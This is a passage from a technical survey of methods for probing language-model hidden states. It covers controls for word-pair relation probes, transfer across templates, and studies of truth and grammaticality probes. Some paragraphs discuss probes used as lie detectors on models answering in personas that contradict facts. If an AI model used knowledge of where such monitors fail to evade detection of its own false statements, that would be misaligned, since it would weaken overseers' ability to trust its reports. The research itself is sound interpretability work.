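Re-pairing removes single-word cues from the data. Take two hypernym pairs and exchange their second words:

- Hypernym pairs: dog/animal and rose/flower
- Unrelated pairs: dog/flower and rose/animal

Each word now occurs once in each class and in the same slot, so a probe on either word alone can do no better than 50%. A probe that adds a score for the first word to a score for the second can get at most three of the four pairs right, because the two true pairs' scores have the same sum as the two false pairs' scores. If a linear probe reliably scores above 75% over complete sets of four, the model must have combined the words. All four pairs of a set should stay in the same fold.

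The method also works for synonyms and antonyms. Big/large and little/small are synonyms, and the same four words form the antonym pairs big/small and little/large. For hypernyms and hyponyms, the method works with words from the middle of the hierarchy, such as "dog", which comes first both in dog/animal and in dog/beagle. Reversing every pair is not enough, because "animal" would then come first only in hyponym pairs and second only in hypernym pairs.

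Even with re-pairing, a probe can separate the original pairs from the re-paired ones by relatedness alone, because "dog" and "animal" occur in the same texts more often than "dog" and "flower" do. Adding pairs like dog/tail, which are related in another way, makes the test harder.

### Random labels and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a direct measure of how much a probe can memorize. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They tested selectivity on part-of-speech tagging with the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

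| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking its hidden layer helped. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not help consistently. Selectivity also changed the comparison of ELMo's layers. The first layer was slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

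With word pairs, the researcher can assign a random label to each second word and give that label to every pair ending in the word. This control requires the training and test sets to share words, so it can't use the same split as the first control. If 70% of the test pairs end in a word from the training set and there are five equally common labels, perfect memorization gives an accuracy of 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.76. If no words are shared, any probe scores about 0.20, and selectivity is accuracy minus chance. Tikhomirova and Wulff's random-label scores were never above zero because each word occurred only once in their data.

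Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that a lookup table solves the random task perfectly for known words. Selectivity therefore rewards probes for being bad at memorizing, although knowing a language involves a good deal of memorizing. They prefer to use the strongest available probe and compare the hidden states with vectors that identify only the word:

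gain = H(T | word vectors) − H(T | hidden states)

H is the uncertainty about the label T, in bits, that remains after the probe has made its prediction. One task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. In English, 1.00 bit of uncertainty remained with fastText vectors and 0.45 with BERT. The difference of 0.55 bits is about 12% of the initial 4.48 bits, the largest share among eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages.

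For word pairs, Pimentel and colleagues' baseline is more useful than selectivity because it also controls for general properties of words that a probe need not memorize. Their argument for using the strongest probe is less convincing here, because a strong probe can compare the two words itself, and the aim is usually to find out whether the model has compared them.

### An untrained model and an empty template

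An untrained model has the same design as the real one but random weights. It still gives each word a distinctive state, and attention still mixes the tokens. If the training and test sets share words, a probe on the untrained model can score well above chance, much as Vulić and colleagues' random vectors did. If the sets share no words, a high score suggests that the probe is using clues from how the words are split into tokens. For example, "happy" and "unhappy" may share a token, and a longer first word shifts the position of every token after it. Hewitt and Liang cite a finding that smaller training sets separate trained from untrained models more clearly, presumably because memorizing takes more examples than learning a general rule.

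The researcher tests the template alone by replacing every token of the two words with the same placeholder, keeping the number of tokens unchanged. If the template is fixed, sentences with equal token counts become identical, so no probe can distinguish them. A score above chance therefore means the sentences still differ, for example because "animal" and "insect" take "an" instead of "a", because the wording was fitted to the part of speech, or because the token counts are uneven.

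Nonsense words test whether the template biases a probe towards one answer. The researcher trains the probe on real pairs and then applies it to sentences like "Consider blick and dap together". These have no correct label, though "unrelated" would be a reasonable answer to most of them. If the probe labels 60% of the nonsense pairs antonyms in "A and B are connected" but only 20% in "The word A relates to B", the first template probably biases the probe towards antonyms. Invented words often split into more tokens than real ones, so the researcher also needs to match their token counts to those of the real words.

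### From 0.85 to 0.05

The numbers in this example are invented. A probe has to separate hypernym pairs from unrelated pairs, with equal numbers of each, so chance accuracy is 0.50. All training sets are the same size.

| Test | Words shared between training and test? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both words in the template | Yes | 0.85 |
| Random labels attached to the second words | Yes | 0.70 |
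| Both words in the template | No | 0.74 |
| First word only | No | 0.57 |
| Second word only | No | 0.66 |
| Both words, from separate sentences | No | 0.69 |
| Untrained model | No | 0.51 |
| Empty slots | No | 0.50 |

The headline score is 0.85, which is 0.35 above chance. It falls by 0.11, to 0.74, when the test words are new. The two words separately give 0.69, which is 0.19 above chance, so only 0.05 of the original 0.35 depends on having both words in one sentence.

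Selectivity is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15, three times the effect of the pair. It is larger because it also includes a cue from one word alone. Knowing that "animal" is a general term helps with the real labels but not with the random ones.

The 0.05 is also uncertain. Suppose the test has 400 pairs, and the probe on the full template gets 40 right that the probe on separate sentences gets wrong, and the reverse is true for 20. The difference is 20/400 = 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.019, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. Resampling by pair would give a similar range. The figure may also understate what the model does, because comparing the words cannot improve an answer the probe already gets right from "animal" alone. A re-paired test set would remove that cue and give a cleaner estimate.

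### Separating the word from its context

Two studies from 2026 measured how much of a result comes from the word itself and how much from its surroundings. Cao and colleagues removed each contribution in turn from the states of nouns in natural sentences, then trained new probes on what was left. Retraining matters because a probe trained on intact states may fail on altered ones only because they differ from its training data.

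To remove the word, they replaced it with a mask token in two bidirectional models, ModernBERT (a newer relative of BERT) and LLaDA (a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked words). In Llama, they read the token before the word instead. To remove the context, they altered attention so that each token attended either only to itself or equally to all tokens. The table gives the average loss in F1 score from removing the word, then from removing the context.

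| Relation | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.06 |
| Meronymy | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Synonymy | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Unrelated | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.16 |

The word mattered more in Llama, and the context mattered more in the other two models. The paper's text reverses this in two places, but its tables, abstract and conclusion support it. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models learned to predict words. It may also come from the method, because a mask token can use the text on both sides of the missing word, while the preceding token used for Llama can use only the text on the left. Llama would then have less information to make up for the missing word, so removing it would have a larger effect.

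These figures do not apply to templates. The two nouns in each pair came from different sentences, so the context included topics and phrases that a template excludes. In a template, the only context that varies is the other word. A researcher could adapt the method by blocking all later tokens' access to the first word and then retraining the probe. If the score hardly changes, the probe was not relying on a comparison made by the model.

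Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. They ran natural sentences through six causal models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They averaged each word's states within each class, then subtracted what the word has in common across classes and what the class has in common across words. The remainder is specific to a word in one class, such as "walk" as a verb. Using this remainder, a probe could tell noun from verb uses of the same word with up to 94% accuracy. When they shuffled the labels within each word, accuracy fell to about 50%.

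But nouns and verbs follow different words. The remainder might simply be left over from "the" or "to". To estimate this share, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map W that predicts a token's state from the one before it:

h(t) ≈ W · h(t − 1)

They fitted W on other words, applied it to the tokens before the words under study, and measured how closely the predicted remainder matched the real one. At the deepest layer, the preceding context explained between 8% and 21% of the remainder. In the models trained on small, child-oriented corpora, it explained up to 44% a quarter of the way up the layers. Using a nonlinear map instead changed the share by at most three percentage points.

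The other 79 to 92% is best read as an upper limit on what the model builds at the word, because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens that the token just before the word does not hold, and the map would not capture it. For "Consider dog and animal together" in a causal model, the corresponding check is a probe on "and", where any success has to come from "dog".

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the word and its class had separate effects and nothing depended on their combination. Nonlinear networks still developed a component specific to the combination. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but it was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A small but statistically significant effect of the pair in the hidden states can therefore arise even when there is no relation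 to learn. It is evidence of a relation only if it predicts the labels of new pairs.

### Information that the model may not use

If a probe passes every control, we know only that the relation can be read from the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues proved that if every input produces different states, the states together contain exactly as much information about a label as the text does. In a fixed template, only the two words vary, so a perfect probe would be equivalent to a table that lists the relation for each word pair, and we would learn nothing about the model from its score. A limited probe's score does depend on the model, because it measures how accessible the information is.

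Even when a probe can extract information from a model's hidden states, the model may not use it. For this reason, Cao and colleagues make no claims about practical tasks. They add that a model may do well on a task without explicit access to the knowledge the task seems to require. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. For example, a researcher could remove the direction a hypernymy probe relies on while the model processes "A dog is a kind of", and check whether this lowers the probability of "animal" more than removing a random direction does. If it does, the model uses something along that direction in that sentence. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy that the probe did not need.

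## Whether a probe works in sentences it was not trained on

A probe can pass every control for word identity and still work only in the templates it was trained on. If a pattern specific to those sentences predicts the labels as well as the relation does, the probe may learn that pattern instead of the relation. The direct way to check is to test the probe on an unseen template, meaning one that was not used to train it.

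### Leaving out one template at a time

Suppose a study has five templates and 1,000 word pairs. The researcher sets aside 200 pairs, trains a probe on the other 800 in four of the templates, and tests it on the 200 pairs in the fifth, so both the pairs and the template are new to the probe. Repeating this with each template left out in turn gives five probes and five scores.

A low score does not yet mean that the probe failed to transfer, because the template may be hard for any probe. The researcher therefore also trains a probe that has seen the template, with the same number of sentences:

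drop(k) = accuracy on template k after training on k and three others − accuracy on template k after training on the four others

The table gives invented results for separating hypernym pairs from unrelated pairs, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Template k | Trained with k | Trained without k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider A and B together | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| The word A relates to B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
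| The list contains the word "A" and the word "B" | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Someone mentioned A before B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| First came A, then B | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

When the probe is trained without the tested template, its accuracy averages 0.73. This average hides the near failure on the last template, where accuracy is 0.58, so a paper should report all five scores and point out the worst. The lowest of several scores tends to underestimate the true accuracy, just as the best layer's score tends to overestimate it. If the true accuracy were 0.79 on all five templates and errors were independent, the lowest score on 200 pairs would average about 0.76, far above 0.58.

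Leaving out one template is a weak test if a near copy stays in the training set. If three templates join the words with "and", for example, the researcher should also leave out all three at once. The researcher must also choose the layer without using the left-out templates. A good way to do this is to leave out templates within the training set in turn and pick the layer where probes transfer best to them, because the layer with the highest accuracy on templates the probe was trained on can transfer poorly.

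The last test uses natural sentences that contain both words. Training a probe only on neutral templates is safer than training it on natural text, because the probe can't learn from the templates that "and other" goes with hypernyms. But the language model itself may use the phrase. Its state at "animals" in "dogs and other animals" could reflect hypernymy because the sentence states it, so sentences with such phrases need a separate score.

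### Finding the cause of a failure

When a probe fails on a new template, refitting parts of it can narrow down the cause. The researcher first puts some training pairs into the new template and refits only the probe's intercept b, keeping its weights fixed. If that does not help, the researcher trains new weights. The table shows three possible outcomes for a template on which the original probe scores 0.58.

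| New intercept | New weights | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.77 | The template shifted all the states alike |
| 0.59 | 0.77 | The direction that separates the classes changed |
| 0.59 | 0.60 | A linear probe cannot read the relation from these states |

For a yes-or-no question, adding a constant to every score does not change AUROC, because the probe still ranks the items in the same order. High AUROC with low accuracy therefore suggests a problem with the intercept. A study that reports only AUROC cannot detect such a shift, and any failure it finds is in the weights.

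A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so retraining it on only 200 word pairs in a new template may give a poor result just because it overfits. A fair comparison would be another probe trained on the same number of pairs in one of the old templates.

Some cases fall between needing only a new intercept and needing entirely new weights. Leask and Al Moubayed studied probes moved from a base model to its fine-tuned version and found that some of the poor transfer came from simple transformations of the space. A researcher can run a similar check on two templates because the same pairs appear in both. The researcher fits a linear map, without labels, from the states in the new template to those in the old one, then applies the old probe to the mapped states. If accuracy recovers on new pairs, the two templates organize the pairs in much the same way but along different directions.

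A relation that a probe cannot read at one token may be readable at another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a standard truth probe on answers from models playing personas that contradict the facts. When the probe read the statement's last token, its two scores were 0.63 and 0.61, close to chance. Both rose to 0.90 when it read the marker that ends the model's turn.

### True and false statements about cities

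The best evidence on transfer comes from probes that separate true statements from false ones. Many of their datasets consist of word pairs in a fixed sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", so the pair alone determines whether the statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built several such datasets and tested whether a probe trained on one worked on the others. They used three Llama 2 models and read the state at the final full stop. Their simplest probe takes the difference between two averages,

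θ = mean state of true statements − mean state of false statements

and calls a statement true if θ · h is positive, after subtracting the dataset's average from every state. Some transfer was impressive. With the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the same with "smaller") were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

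Training on "larger" alone gave a very different result on "smaller". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published accuracies with those of a classifier given only the wording. When trained on "larger" and tested on "smaller", this classifier scored 0.00, presumably because it had learned which numbers make a statement true when they come first, and those rules are all reversed for "smaller". The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, hardly better. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, well above the wording classifier but still about chance.

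An accuracy near zero is evidence of a strong signal with the wrong sign. Marks and Tegmark explain it by a second feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. For cities, that feature might be how closely two names are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, but "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false. Training on statements together with their opposites makes such a feature useless to the probe, and this training improved transfer to other datasets.

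### What "not" does to a truth probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had found that two existing kinds of truth probe failed in very basic ways, such as on statements with "not". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Their account can be written as

h ≈ m + τ · g + τ · p · q

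where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and m is the average state for that kind of statement. The direction g marks truth in both kinds, while q changes sign with "not". True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + q, so what it picks up in negated ones is proportional to

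(g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|²

On negated statements, the probe works if g is longer than q, performs at chance if they are equally long, and swaps true and false if q is longer. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on affirmative and negated statements so that it could separate g from q. *Truth is Universal* reports that this classifier detected lies in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

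Later work found that the balance between g and q depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,116 city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers. The balance shifted from q to g in the order the formula predicts: at layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and g about 10%, at layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that g explained more than q.

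Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negation to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Probes on Llama 2 7B failed on all six topics, those on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct succeeded on all six. Success only meant an AUROC above 0.5, so even the probes that succeeded on all six may have performed poorly. The failures are more informative, because random guessing would score above 0.5 on about half the topics.

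The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between models. Bao and colleagues read one layer per model, where true and false statements were easiest to separate. For Llama 3.1 8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found g and q evenly matched in the instruction-tuned version. The smaller model might have done better if Bao and colleagues had read it a few layers later.

For a study of word pairs, the result in layers 4 to 10 looks less like a failure. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true because the city and country do not match, so a probe with an AUROC of 0 on these truth labels would have an AUROC of 1 if the label were whether the city lies in the country. In these layers, then, the probe correctly separates matching pairs from mismatched ones with or without "not". The wording alone gives little information about which city is in which country, so the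 model must already have used what it learned about the two places, although Poulis and colleagues suggest that early probes capture surface features.

A word-pair study can also use negation to test a probe. Negating "A and B are connected" changes whether the sentence is true but not how A and B are related, so each pair keeps its label in "A and B are not connected". If a probe trained on affirmative templates reverses its answers on the negated sentences, it was detecting how true or plausible the sentence is. If its answers stay the same, it did not depend on that cue.

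### Instructions and harder statements

Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the city statements. They compared the weights of a probe trained on these prompts with those of the probe trained on plain statements. For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine near 0. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the relevant layers, so the last token did not cause the difference. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had very similar directions.

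Two probes can have a low cosine and still work on each other's sentences. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe that uses only the first number and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of 0, yet each is perfect in both templates. Transfer therefore has to be measured directly. Here, the AUROC of probes trained on plain statements fell a lot on the instructed version in some layers, and on the counting tasks described next the drop was large throughout.

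Those tasks include examples of both kinds of failure that a new intercept cannot fix. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present along a different direction. For sums with three operations under the question about correctness, even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59, so there was little information at that layer and token that any linear probe could use.

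### From templated facts to stories

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained probes only on template sentences and tested them on much freer text. They generated random facts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, and wrote them in fixed sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy." For the test, GPT-3.5 rewrote each set of facts as a short story and translated the story into Spanish. They probed Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

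One set of probes identified names, countries, jobs and foods at single tokens. Each value had its own direction, the average hidden state for that value minus the average over all values of the same type. A second step matched each country, job and food to a person. Feng and colleagues found 50 dimensions of the 5,120-dimensional hidden state in which tokens that belong together have similar vectors. Swapping this part of the state between two people made the model swap their attributes when it answered questions, so the model uses it. This is better evidence about a relation between words than most probing studies offer, although the relation comes from the text and not from the words' meanings.

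The probes still worked on the stories and the Spanish translations. Feng and colleagues compared them with asking the model questions about each text. The probes did about as well as the questions on all three kinds of text when scored by the overlap between recovered and true facts, but significantly worse on the Spanish stories when scored by the share of texts with every fact correct. The second measure is strict because each text contains six facts. A method that gets each fact right 90% of the time, independently, gets all six right only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

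The English stories are an easier test than they look. A story about Carol in Italy still contains the words "Carol" and "Italy", so the probes may have found familiar words in new surroundings. In the Spanish texts, the names stay the same and "Italia" is close to "Italy", but "apples" becomes "manzanas". Feng and colleagues suspect that the food probe caused much of the loss on these texts, as we would expect if the probes relied partly on the words' form.

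### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The largest transfer test used probes for grammaticality. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (July 2026) used 40 datasets from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a rule of English grammar. Each dataset covers one kind of error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. Li and Kim trained difference-of-means probes on each dataset and tested them on all 40, for 25 causal language models.

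A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. At the final punctuation mark, the share of successful combinations ranged from 8% for the smallest model (14 million parameters) to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out combinations within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the share by only about two points on average. This threshold for success is low, though, because a probe with about 55% accuracy can meet it. Even the five models with the strongest results averaged only about 67% accuracy in English.

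Li and Kim tested whether similarity between datasets could explain such transfer. They measured how similar each pair of datasets was in sentence length, shared words and the cosine similarity of their hidden states. All three measures correlated with accuracy at the final token, so probes transferred better between similar sentences. But when they used a regression to remove the effect of all three, accuracy stayed well above that of the shuffled-label probes.

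The regression can only remove resemblances that someone thought to measure, and BLiMP's sentences all come from the same kind of generator. Two other tests avoid these problems. Li and Kim also trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. The best model's probes succeeded on 94% of the 67 BLiMP datasets. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from news and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. Their probe separated good from bad sentences in BLiMP and two other English collections better than the model's own probabilities did. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe also did better in Swedish (an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.66), although it was trained only on English.

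Li and Kim tested whether probes for grammaticality relied on sentence probability. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to label improbable sentences as grammatical. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. This method also suits word pairs. A researcher who suspects that a hypernym probe relies on word frequency could train it on hypernym pairs with a rare category name and unrelated pairs with a common second word, then test it on ordinary pairs.

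The comparison between datasets can also be made between templates. Training a probe on each of five templates alone and testing it on the other four gives 20 scores. If the scores fall steeply as the training and test templates share fewer words, the probe probably depends on the wording, and an average over similar templates will overstate how well it works on other sentences.

### Abstract and concrete words

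A small informal experiment shows how much a template can inflate a partly real effect. An independent researcher had used a sparse autoencoder to find that abstract and concrete words activated largely separate features in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. But the two groups had different templates, such as "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and "One of the components of limestone is". The researcher then ran the same ten abstract and ten concrete words in other contexts and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features active in both groups divided by the number active in either. A lower value means a clearer separation.

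| Context | Overlap between abstract and concrete |
|---|---|
| Original templates, different for each group | 0.059 |
| Four templates shared by both groups | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The word alone | 0.154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The original templates evidently exaggerated the separation, but the researcher concluded that they did not create it, since it persisted without them. This is plausible for the shared templates and single words. The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret because it lacks a baseline. Two random groups of words would not overlap completely either, and pairs of categories that the researcher had earlier called weakly separated, such as animate and inanimate, scored 0.28 to 0.29.

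The individual features were less stable than the overall separation. Fifty-seven features favoured concrete words in at least four of the five template types, but only 18 favoured abstract words as consistently. All 75 were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, though the researcher did not check whether they still favoured the same group. About 30% seemed to reflect accidental patterns in the word list, including one feature that responds to the letter m. Changing the template cannot remove these patterns, because they come from the words themselves.

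### A poorly fitted probe or a different representation

When a probe does worse on new templates, either it learned something narrower than the relation, or the model represents the relation differently or less clearly in the new sentence. Diera and Scherp's result on "A occurs with B" left the same question open.

Poor transfer to new templates doesn't rule out a single direction that works in all templates. Training one probe on old and new templates together seems the obvious way to check for one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on certain kinds of lie failed on ordinary factual statements, in one case with an AUROC of about 0.28, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

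But finding such a direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Let s₁ and s₂ be the differences between the class averages in two templates, each scaled to length 1, and let the probe be their sum. Then

(s₁ + s₂) · s₁ = (s₁ + s₂) · s₂ = 1 + cos(s₁, s₂)

The separation along the sum of the two directions is positive in both templates unless the directions are exact opposites. A joint probe can therefore separate the averages in both templates even if the model represents the relation along unrelated directions. With K templates whose directions are at right angles, the sum still separates the averages in every template, but the separation is smaller by a factor of √K than along each template's own direction, so noise causes more errors. The joint probe therefore has to be tested on a template it was not trained on. If it works there, the templates share something. If it works only on the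 templates it was trained on, it has probably just combined their separate directions.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested the other explanation by training new probes on the altered sentences. Using ten models, they altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inserting "not", reversing the order of clauses, or translating them into French or Spanish. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of altered sentence, so a mismatch between training and test sentences could not explain a low score.

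On the original simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell steadily as typing errors, punctuation and unusual word order made the sentences less predictable for the model. Translation also lowered it, but without making the sentences measurably less predictable. Negation had no effect on a small network of the kind that Levinstein and Herrmann had found to fail on negated statements. The earlier failures of that kind of probe on negation were therefore mainly due to how it was fitted.

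The other losses suggest that the representation itself degrades, but some of the changes could cause this in uninteresting ways. A typing error can make a city's name unrecognizable, and a machine translation can turn a true statement into a false or meaningless one. Reversing the clauses changes the last word, where Haller and colleagues read the hidden state. Neutral templates written in ordinary English should cause much smaller losses. Still, the average surprisal of each template is worth reporting next to its score, because if retrained probes do worst in the most surprising sentences, the wording is a more likely cause than the relation.
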